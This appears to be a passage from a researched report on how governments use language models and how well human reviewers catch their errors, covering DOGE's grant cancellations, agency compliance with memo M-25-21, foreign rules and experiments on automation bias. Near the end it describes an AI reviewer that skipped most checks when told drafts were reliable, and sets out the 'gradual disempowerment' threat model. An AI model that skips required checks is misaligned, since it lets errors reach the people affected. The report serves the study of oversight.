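The ChatGPT review of humanities grants fits the definition well, because the model's answers affected free speech and access to a federal programme, and DOGE adopted the model's reasons as its own. But DOGE chose those grants in March 2025, before M-25-21 was issued. The Biden-era memorandum was still formally in force and evidently did not stop DOGE.

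The contract tool at Veterans Affairs (VA) also came about two weeks too early for the rules to apply. Even if they had applied, the case would be harder to judge. Cancelling maintenance of patient lifts could affect patients' safety, but VA would argue that its staff made the decisions and the tool only produced a list.

HUD received SweetREX after the memo took effect. None of the 15 categories mentions writing or repealing rules, but the list is not exhaustive, and repealing a housing rule can affect access to housing. HUD could reply that lawyers were going to edit the drafts. The same argument could arise over Gemini's drafts at the Transportation Department. One could reasonably leave rulemaking out, since public comment and court review already provide checks that a person refused a benefit doesn't get, but those checks are much weaker if nobody outside the agency knows that a model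 picked the rules to repeal.

Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals would be the clearest match for M-25-21's list of high-impact uses, because the list includes decisions on benefits. But the memo does not apply to state or local governments, so it does not cover Nevada's tool, New York's chatbot, or the use of ChatGPT in Everett and Bellingham. Federal assistants for emails and briefings are usually covered but not high-impact. A report with invented references is also not high-impact in most cases, since it doesn't decide anything about a particular person.

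### Who met the April deadline

Agencies' 2025 inventories, most of them published early in 2026, listed 445 high-impact uses. Brookings found that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information on safeguards. The deadline had not yet passed, and a blank field does not prove that nobody tested the tool, but the Biden administration had introduced similar requirements in March 2024.

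FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies after the deadline for the article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table combines their findings with later reporting on the FBI and DHS.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Said it complied, and filled in every compliance field |
| Labor | 1 | Said it complied |
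| NASA | 1 | Said it had safeguards in place, but its independent review was unfinished |
| State | 2 | Some requirements met, with no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Some requirements not met |
| Energy | 2 deployed, then none | Reclassified both as not high-impact |
| FBI | 9 deployed | No requirements completed in the January inventory |
| Homeland Security | More than 50, at various stages | Updated its inventory months late |

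Veterans Affairs is the best evidence that a large agency could do the work in time. It had far more high-impact uses than most agencies, and it moved four other uses out of deployment or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped every use that fell short. The threat of having to stop seems to have had some effect, although the evidence is the agencies' own statements, not an outside audit.

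The Energy Department's two reclassified uses were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Reclassifying them may well have been correct, because a general office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights, but it also removed the obligation to test them. Brookings matched 207 uses across the government that agencies had put in the riskier category in 2024. Agencies kept 175 there in 2025 and downgraded 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

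Waivers have been rare. The Department of Energy used one to skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it did not classify the tool as high-impact. An agency that can reclassify a tool or call it a pilot has little need for a waiver, which it must justify to OMB.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes both alternatives. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards information it had already published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025. A pilot is exempt only if it is limited in scale and duration, and the department did not explain how this one qualified.

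The same update contained a much better entry for a translation tool that the immigration agency uses in interviews, with details of the vendor, the risks and how the agency was addressing them. But the tool had been in use since June 2025, while the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. People whose interviews depended on its translations could not have learned from the public record that it was in use.

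### Missing paperwork at the FBI and the tax agency

The FBI's nine high-impact uses were all in law enforcement, and vendors built eight of them, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026). The Justice Department, which reports for the FBI, missed the April deadline and had not posted an update when FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) appeared. By then the FBI had 139 approved uses, compared with 50 in its January inventory.

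Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, says a review board tests each use in a variety of environments. If so, the bureau may have done some of the required work. Outsiders cannot judge how good the tests were. For a tool that suggests who a suspect might be, they would need at least its error rate to do so.

Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up* describes these nine systems with missing paperwork as biometric identification, facial recognition and automated analysis, so most are probably not language models. The FBI also uses AI for translation and summaries, but the missing paperwork is not a finding about language models.

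TIGTA, the inspector general for tax, audited five deployed high-impact AI uses that help the Internal Revenue Service choose which tax returns to examine. ExecutiveGov reports that two of the five had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance, so none had an assessment written for M-25-21. Four had no records of data-quality testing, although staff said they had done the testing.

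The lack of data tests matters because all five systems take data from a warehouse that, according to its own web page, users should not rely on in place of the original systems for operational decisions. An old address or wrong income figure in the warehouse could lead a model to pick the wrong taxpayer for an audit, even if the model works as designed.

The account does not specify what kind of models these are. At least some are likely to be older scoring systems, because the IRS began using AI to select returns in 2017, before today's kind of language model existed. Those systems should be easier to document than a language model.

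The IRS promised to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after it should have either completed them or stopped using the systems. ExecutiveGov mentions no suspension in the meantime. The agency's research office said the Treasury had still not given it guidance on the memo by July. Switching off a system that helps choose audits could also cost the government far more than a late assessment. This is a weakness of the rule, because its only penalty is to stop using a tool, and agencies have a good reason not to apply that penalty to the tools they depend on most.

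### A disputed fraud pilot at the Small Business Administration

The inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found more basic gaps in September 2026. According to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026), the agency had no finished AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and its AI governance board had never met. The SBA had reported no high-impact uses, but without a process for identifying them, its report is weak evidence that there were none.

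The auditors disagreed with managers about a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. The SBA signed a $300,000 contract for the pilot with the data company Palantir in January 2026 but did not include the pilot in its inventory. Managers told the auditors that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

The auditors have the better argument, because fraud detection in government services is one of the 15 presumed categories and an investigation can badly damage a small firm. Managers could still be right if investigators examine each loan from scratch and the flag only determines which file they open first, but managers would have to document this. The exemption for limited pilots is also hard to rely on, because the SBA said in July that it was expanding its work with Palantir. Bracken does not report whether the system uses a language model.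 The SBA accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations.

These audits provide little direct evidence about language models, and some of the retired DHS systems were of an older kind, such as a score introduced in 2019 to predict whether immigrants would abscond. But agencies have started to use language models in sensitive work. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reports that ICE uses commercial language models to review and categorise incoming tips, and another generative tool to extract information from criminal records and warrants. No published audit appears to have measured how often either makes a mistake.

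### Rules in the European Union, Britain and Canada

The EU's AI Act is a law that covers companies as well as public bodies. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making are internal government policies, like M-25-21.

| | What triggers the rules | Who checks | What the public learns | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
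| United States | Output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | The agency, including an internal reviewer | Yearly inventory and summaries of waivers | The agency must stop the use |
| European Union | Use in a listed high-risk area, with exceptions | Usually the developer, then the public body, with national regulators above them | Public database for many uses, and notice to people affected | Regulators can order changes or withdrawal, and fine companies |
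| United Kingdom | Tool significantly influences decisions affecting the public, or deals with the public directly | The department | A published record for each tool | The standard sets no penalty |
| Canada | System makes or helps make an administrative decision | The department, with peer review for riskier systems | Published impact assessment, and notice to people affected | The Treasury Board can use its ordinary powers over departments |

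The EU's list of high-risk uses of AI includes assessing eligibility for public benefits and helping to examine asylum applications. Before first using a system for these purposes, a public body must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell those affected that it is using the system. The duty to tell people is stronger than in the American memo, which has no general requirement to do so.

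But the Act exempts some tools that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and do not materially influence the decision. A developer could argue that summarising an interview is preparatory, and a claimant could reply that the summary determined what the official knew. The dispute would resemble the American one over "principal basis".

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including benefits and asylum, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Nobody can audit compliance with these duties yet. Each member state can decide whether its public bodies have to pay fines.

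Britain's standard applies more broadly, because it covers tools that significantly influence a decision even if they are not its principal basis. It seems to cover the Home Office's asylum summaries. Departments must describe how a tool works, why they use it and how people oversee it, but the standard does not require the tool to reach any level of accuracy. Publishing a record on a government website also does much less for asylum seekers than telling them that officials used the tool on their claim.

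Compliance was slow at first, even though publishing a record is much easier than testing a tool. The standard became mandatory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 records by January.

Canada's directive has been in effect since 2019 and is the most specific about human involvement. Officials fill in a questionnaire that assigns a system to one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, and experts must review the system before the department uses it. The directive also covers systems that only assist an official, so a department would find it harder to exclude a tool by arguing that staff make the decision. It applies only to the federal government, so it would not have covered the education and health plans in Newfoundland and Labrador.

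None of the three specifies how long an official should spend on a case or how many outputs to check. Japan's standard for its civil-service agents doesn't either, as far as Japanese reporting describes it. A single number for every tool would be a bad idea, since a translation and a benefits refusal need different amounts of care, but governments could still require each agency to set and publish its own number.

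### The staff who do the overseeing

ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the US Defense Department's Responsible AI Division, the office responsible for internal checks, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. A council the division had set up to coordinate this work across the department stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that joint discussion could have eased. The department agreed to fix the staffing and give the council a charter.

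Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said at an October 2026 event that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and then report back, with as little access as possible and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. A senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection supported keeping people involved at the same event.

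Rojas's approach is reasonable for some security work, and M-25-21 allows for cases where an automatic safety mechanism has to act before a person can approve the action. The approach would not work for farm loan decisions, because an agent with access to a single file can still misread that file, and network monitoring would not detect the mistake.

GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes closer audits of how the government uses and oversees AI, and faster hiring of specialists in AI and data science (Will, 2026, *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). Many people have left GAO's IT unit, though Will gives no figures. That unit supports GAO's internal systems, so the departures are only an indirect sign of how many AI audits GAO can carry out.

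Auditors have started to use language models themselves. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the inspector general at Veterans Affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, questionnaire answers, documents and physical observations from inspections of health facilities. This could let a small team get through far more evidence. But, as with the British asylum summaries, inspectors may never follow up a problem that the model leaves out.

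## Who checked the output, and could they have caught the errors

In nearly every documented case, an official either reviewed the model's output or was supposed to. How much the review helped depended on what the reviewer could see, how long they had, and whether they could reject the answer. The table leaves out the Internal Revenue Service because the published evidence on it covers staffing and service, not individual outputs.

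| Case | Material given to the model | Criterion | Reviewer | Time allowed | Who found the errors | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs contracts | First 10,000 characters of each contract | "Munchable", mainly by distance from patient care | VA staff | Not known for this list | Reporters and outside specialists | No count of rejected flags |
| Humanities grants | Short descriptions | Relates "at all" to DEI | Two DOGE employees, then the acting chair | Overnight, for the acting chair | Grantees, through a lawsuit | Court ruled the terminations unlawful after 13 months |
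| HUD regulations | Each section and the statutes it cites | Nine legal and economic tests | Programme staff, sometimes lawyers | Half an hour of lawyers' time per section for a proposed rule (DOGE estimate) | Unclear, though the press reported complaints | No known repeal to reverse |
| Transportation rules | Keywords, in a demonstration | None stated | Rule-writing staff | 30 days from idea to draft | Staff at the demonstration | No published rule known |
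| British asylum interviews | Interview transcript | Summarise the claim | Caseworker, with specialists checking a small sample | No fixed limit known | Home Office specialists | Effect on decisions unknown |
| Nevada unemployment appeals | Hearing transcript and evidence | State unemployment law | Referee | Three to five minutes (2025 estimate) | The state, in testing | Delayed launch, no results since |
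| British and Japanese assistants | Whatever the official supplied | The official's request | The same official | No fixed limit | Users and departmental researchers | No count of corrections |
| Everett and Bellingham | Prompts and pasted text | The employee's request | Usually the same employee | No fixed limit | Staff, then reporters | Staff corrected most errors in official drafts |
| New York's business chatbot | A question and city web pages | Answer from the city's rules | Nobody | None | Reporters | A warning, then a decision to close it |
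| Deloitte's Australian report | Source list and unfinished citations | A citation style | Deloitte, then a department official | Not known | An academic | Corrected report after three months, partial refund |
| US children's health report | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Reporters | New references, the first within hours |

Outsiders found the errors in five of the 11 cases. The Home Office, Nevada and the British business department found theirs through planned comparisons of the output with transcripts, past appeals or the work of people without the tool. The other agencies mostly relied on someone noticing the errors.

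The table probably makes human review look worse than it is. Reporters write about failures, and a mistake that an employee fixes before the output is used seldom becomes public. Everett and Bellingham are exceptions only because their chat logs were public records.

### Four kinds of failure

Most of the cases combine at least two of the failures below.

| Failure | Examples | What a stronger model would change |
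|---|---|---|
| Missing input | Contracts cut off after a few pages, cost tests without cost data | It could read or fetch more, but not facts that nobody recorded |
| Undefined criterion | "DEI" in the humanities prompt, "critical" equipment at Veterans Affairs | It would apply an unclear test more consistently |
| Model error | $34 million contract values, illegal advice on tips, invented references | It would make fewer of these errors |
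| Weak review | One night for over 1,400 grants, five minutes for a five-hour hearing | Reviewers would face fewer errors, but might check less |

Missing input is partly a technical problem, since a current model could read a whole VA contract. But the contract wouldn't cover VA's staffing, and an asylum transcript can't include answers to questions nobody asked. A good model might detect such a gap, but that helps only if the office accepts "not enough information" as an answer and has someone to deal with those files.

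Undefined criteria are harder to fix with better technology. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, gave one model the same 50 short descriptions of disputes over street space, such as parking against cycle lanes, with different prompts. The model recommended a compromise in 24% of the disputes when a single author had written the prompt, and in about half when the prompts came from a shared collection that community groups had helped write. The pilot was small and the disputes had no correct answers, so it can't show which prompts were better, but it does show how much a model's recommendations can depend on who wrote the prompt.

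A stronger model might ask what an official means by DEI, but that helps only if the official wants an accurate answer, and DOGE wanted more grants to cancel. In Bellingham, the employee wanted to exclude a bidder, so a more capable model that still complied would only have made the bias harder to detect.

Model errors are the most likely to become rarer, but buying the largest model is not a reliable way to avoid them. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on German public-sector tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions. They found that size alone was a poor predictor of quality and that no model was best at everything.

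### Experiments on reviewers

The experiment most similar to work in a benefits office involved 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps and other programmes. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) had each caseworker answer 45 multiple-choice questions about the food-stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100% by planting wrong suggestions.

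Overall, the chatbot's suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy on these deliberately difficult questions from 49% to 70%. But on the questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without help and about 20% with the wrong suggestion. The drop was largest on easy questions, where accuracy fell by about two-thirds, evidently because many caseworkers gave up answers they would have gotten right on their own.

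The caseworkers were also poor judges of their chatbot's accuracy. The correlation between its real accuracy and the accuracy they perceived was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was correct, the caseworkers still got only 65% of the hard questions right.

These results are most relevant to reviewers who work from memory, like a Nevada referee with a few minutes per draft. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, and the median time per question was under 40 seconds. Someone with the policy manual and ten minutes would surely catch more errors.

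Reviewers may not correct an error even when the evidence is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed more than 1,300 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a wrong score, and told some that AI had given the score and others that a person had. In the example that Silicon Canals describes, the marks on the page added up to eight but the score was five. Teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they thought it came from AI, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The experiment tested the effect of the label, not of a language model's prose.

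*Bias in the Loop* (Kern and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI-generated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people corrected fewer errors when they already had a favourable view of AI or when a correction took extra work. HUD's instructions similarly made deletions easier to approve than to reject.

### Trials with public officials

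Two trials used public officials, and both measured the quality of their finished work rather than how many planted errors they caught.

The Colorado labour department tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for workers who have quit their jobs and claimed unemployment benefits. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight adjudicators work through old claims, using the tool only in some weeks. Quality-assurance staff then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing which had involved AI.

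All eight adjudicators called the tool useful. But it saved only four seconds on average, which could easily have been chance, and the reviewers saw no significant difference in quality. Drafting took less time, but the adjudicators used that time to edit the drafts. If Colorado had relied on a satisfaction survey, as several governments have with their AI office assistants, it would probably have judged the tool a success.

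The reviewers also compared the trial's questionnaires with the ones Colorado had originally sent in those cases. They preferred the model's unedited drafts 54% of the time and the originals 31%. They preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote during the trial without AI to the originals by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators in the trial may have been unusually good, or more careful because researchers were watching. They also had no backlog to clear. If the lack of a backlog was the main reason their questionnaires were better than the originals, giving staff more time would have improved the work about as much as the model did. The tool used a small model that could run on the state's own system, so a stronger one might do better.

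*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Some answered questions about insurers' reports, and those with GPT-4o scored 17% higher and finished in 33 minutes instead of 50, by their own timing. Others analysed a dataset, and the AI group scored 12% lower and saved no significant time. This is much better evidence than the British business department's observation of 11 people, and both found gains on documents and losses on data.

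The Irish staff using GPT-4o did worse on questions whose answers were scattered throughout a report than on those whose answers were in one place. Asylum files and appeal hearings are full of scattered facts. GPT-4o is an older model, so current tools may do better, but the result is a good reason to test them on whole files instead of short extracts.

### Expertise and time pressure

How much expertise helps depends on the task. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, years of experience made little difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect among 27 radiologists who saw suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

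Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent when experts did a task from their own job, and that much of the stronger evidence of bias came from online workers with little reason to be careful. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a language model's ratings of teaching videos. They would agree less with a planted error than with a correct rating 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing.

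These findings are compatible if expertise means knowing the particular task well. The caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes, and only 4% said they were very familiar with the questions. An official who has decided asylum claims from one country for five years is better able to catch errors, but most British caseworkers who leave do so within about a year.

No recent experiment appears to have given officials different time limits for checking a language model's drafts, which is a serious gap. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research from aviation, medicine and the military, in which people skipped independent checks more often when they had a lot to attend to. That research predates language models, but fluent prose seems unlikely to make busy people more careful.

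### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Links to the original record are probably the most useful addition to a tool, though there is little direct evidence for this. Gosciak and colleagues recommend showing caseworkers the exact words of the policy, but had not yet tested whether this makes them more accurate. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) provides the clearest test, using models to review an AI agent's work. Models that saw only the agent's final answer could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct work as faulty. They improved greatly once they could also see the agent's actions and the patient records it had received. Human reviewers have the same basic problem, since they cannot spot a misreported blood test result without seeing the original.

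The model's explanation is a poor substitute for the record. In the clinical test, adding the agent's reasoning did not improve detection overall. Physicians in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* often failed to improve, or got worse, after seeing a misleading answer from a language model, and its reasoning did not help them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone.

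The same paper cites evidence that people rely on AI less blindly if they decide before they see its recommendation. Doing this for every file would use up most of the time the tool saves. For one file in 20, an official could write a summary before seeing the model's and then compare the two. This would be one of the few ways to find omissions regularly. A second official could also compare the summaries without knowing which was which, as the Colorado reviewers did.

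Checking a sample can measure the error rate, but it doesn't correct errors in the files outside the sample. Home Office specialists checked 203 live asylum summaries, and 45 failed. If those summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate was probably between 16% and 28%, which is precise enough to decide whether to pause the tool.

Software can do some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. The best system, which used GPT-5, found 84% of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, judging by its F1 score of 55%. Such a system would still help an office that otherwise checks nothing, provided someone investigates the warnings.

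Agencies should also ask vendors how much checking a tool needs, because they cannot work this out from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's. Over 10,000 files, the difference would be nearly 1,000 reviews.

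### How volume reduces checking time

Two formulas link the time a tool saves to the errors that get through:

Time saved per item = manual time − generation time − checking time

Errors released = number of items × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search, in which the share of errors that reviewers miss depends on how long they look. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, a reviewer who checks for V minutes misses it with probability e^(−V/κ). Each additional κ minutes of checking cuts that probability by about 63%.

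The example below uses this formula for an office that summarises case files. All of its figures are assumptions:

- Five officials each have six hours a day for the work, or 1,800 minutes in total.
- Summarising a file by hand takes 60 minutes, so they can do 30 a day.
- With the tool, prompting and waiting take 5 minutes per file.
- One draft in ten contains a serious error.
- Finding an error takes 10 minutes on average, and fixing it takes no extra time.

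| Situation | Files a day | Minutes of checking per file | Minutes saved per file | Errors missed | Errors released a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five officials | 60 | 25 | 30 | 8% | 0.5 |
| Five officials, higher volume | 90 | 15 | 40 | 22% | 2.0 |
| Five officials, triple volume | 180 | 5 | 50 | 61% | 10.9 |
| Three officials | 60 | 13 | 42 | 27% | 1.6 |
| Five officials, triple volume, errors in one draft in 50 | 180 | 5 | 50 | 61% | 2.2 |

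When the volume triples from 60 files a day to 180, the number of errors released rises 22-fold, because there are more drafts and less time to check each one. Losing two of the five officials more than triples the errors released at the same volume. In the last row, the model makes one-fifth as many errors, but the office still releases over four times as many as it did at 60 files a day.

Time savings appear greatest at 180 files a day, where the results are worst, so a manager who looked only at minutes saved would choose that rate.

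The first row is a good outcome. If officials working by hand made a serious error in 3% of files, they would release about 0.9 errors a day across 30 files. With the tool and 25 minutes of checking, they handle twice as many files and release about half as many errors. So the tool can improve both speed and quality if the office uses part of the time saved for checking.

Lijo also suggests working out how long an error must take to correct before a faster process stops being worthwhile. Going from 60 files a day to 180 saves another 20 minutes per file and adds about five released errors per 100 files. The change loses time overall if an error takes more than about 380 minutes (a little over six hours) to correct. An asylum appeal could easily take the judge, lawyers and interpreter more time than that in total, though many errors would never lead to an appeal. The calculation leaves out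 the harm to a claimant whom the government wrongly sends home.

In Lijo's model, a better tool makes the work faster but no more accurate if reviewers sensibly adjust their checking to its error rate, because they check less. Accuracy improves only once the tool is so good that checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten hours to undo, so checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.85%, far below the British asylum tool's. To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is that low, an office would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

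The model assumes that reviewers know how often the tool is wrong, but the Los Angeles caseworkers did not. Lijo tested the effect of misjudging the error rate, using an AI reviewer rather than people. When told that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, the reviewer skipped most of its checks and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true error rate.

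### Two readings of the trend

Two influential papers from 2025 suggest very different outcomes if governments keep extending their use of AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose influence over the state without any AI system trying to seize power. States serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Officials can also refuse an improper order, delay it or tell a reporter. As AI takes over more of this work, a government needs fewer people to cooperate, so it has less reason to listen to them. Each step can seem sensible at the time, and competition makes it hard to hold back.

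The humanities grants partly fit this account, because two DOGE employees using ChatGPT overrode the judgment of many reviewers and staff. But NEH's experts lost influence to other people, not to a machine, and the keyword search alone could have caused much of the damage. The case is better evidence that AI can help a few officials bypass many others than that people in general are losing control.

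Nevada comes closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a court there may have to accept findings of fact that a model wrote and a referee only skimmed. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* adds that people get worse at detecting errors as they get used to highly automated work. If so, a pilot of a few months will overestimate how well reviewers perform after three years.

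The tax agency's experience suggests the opposite, since it had to rush to hire thousands of people after its staff cuts and so clearly still depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly reply that they are describing a gradual process, and that a shortage of clerks in 2026 is weak evidence about 2036. But that also means the present cases cannot do much to confirm or refute their argument.

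In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great changes over decades. They distinguish advances in what models can do from changes in how organisations work, which happen much more slowly. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, and a growing share of human work to involve controlling AI systems. On this view, institutions have time to learn from early failures.

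Nevada delayed its launch because the tool was not accurate enough. Fewer than half of the Japanese officials who answered the survey used their assistant every week. The British business department replaced a general chat tool with narrower ones that are easier to test. Australia changed its contract terms after the Deloitte report.

The DOGE cases are the main problem for this reading, because the contract tool took only days to build and the humanities terminations took only weeks. Institutions adopt new technology slowly when they follow their own procedures, but officials largely bypassed those procedures in these cases. The courts took more than a year to respond.

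The prediction that more people will work on controlling AI has so far been mostly wrong in the United States. The tax agency's AI oversight team shrank while the agency's list of AI uses grew, and most posts in the Defense Department's responsible-AI office were vacant. The best counterexample is Veterans Affairs, which reported meeting the federal deadline for safeguards.

Governments can also lose experienced reviewers without cutting any jobs. Germany had about 5.4 million public employees in 2024, and Dalerci and colleagues report that more than a million of them are expected to retire by 2030. Their paper describes language models as a widely discussed way to fill the gap, but many of the retirees will be the people who know the files well enough to notice when a summary is wrong.
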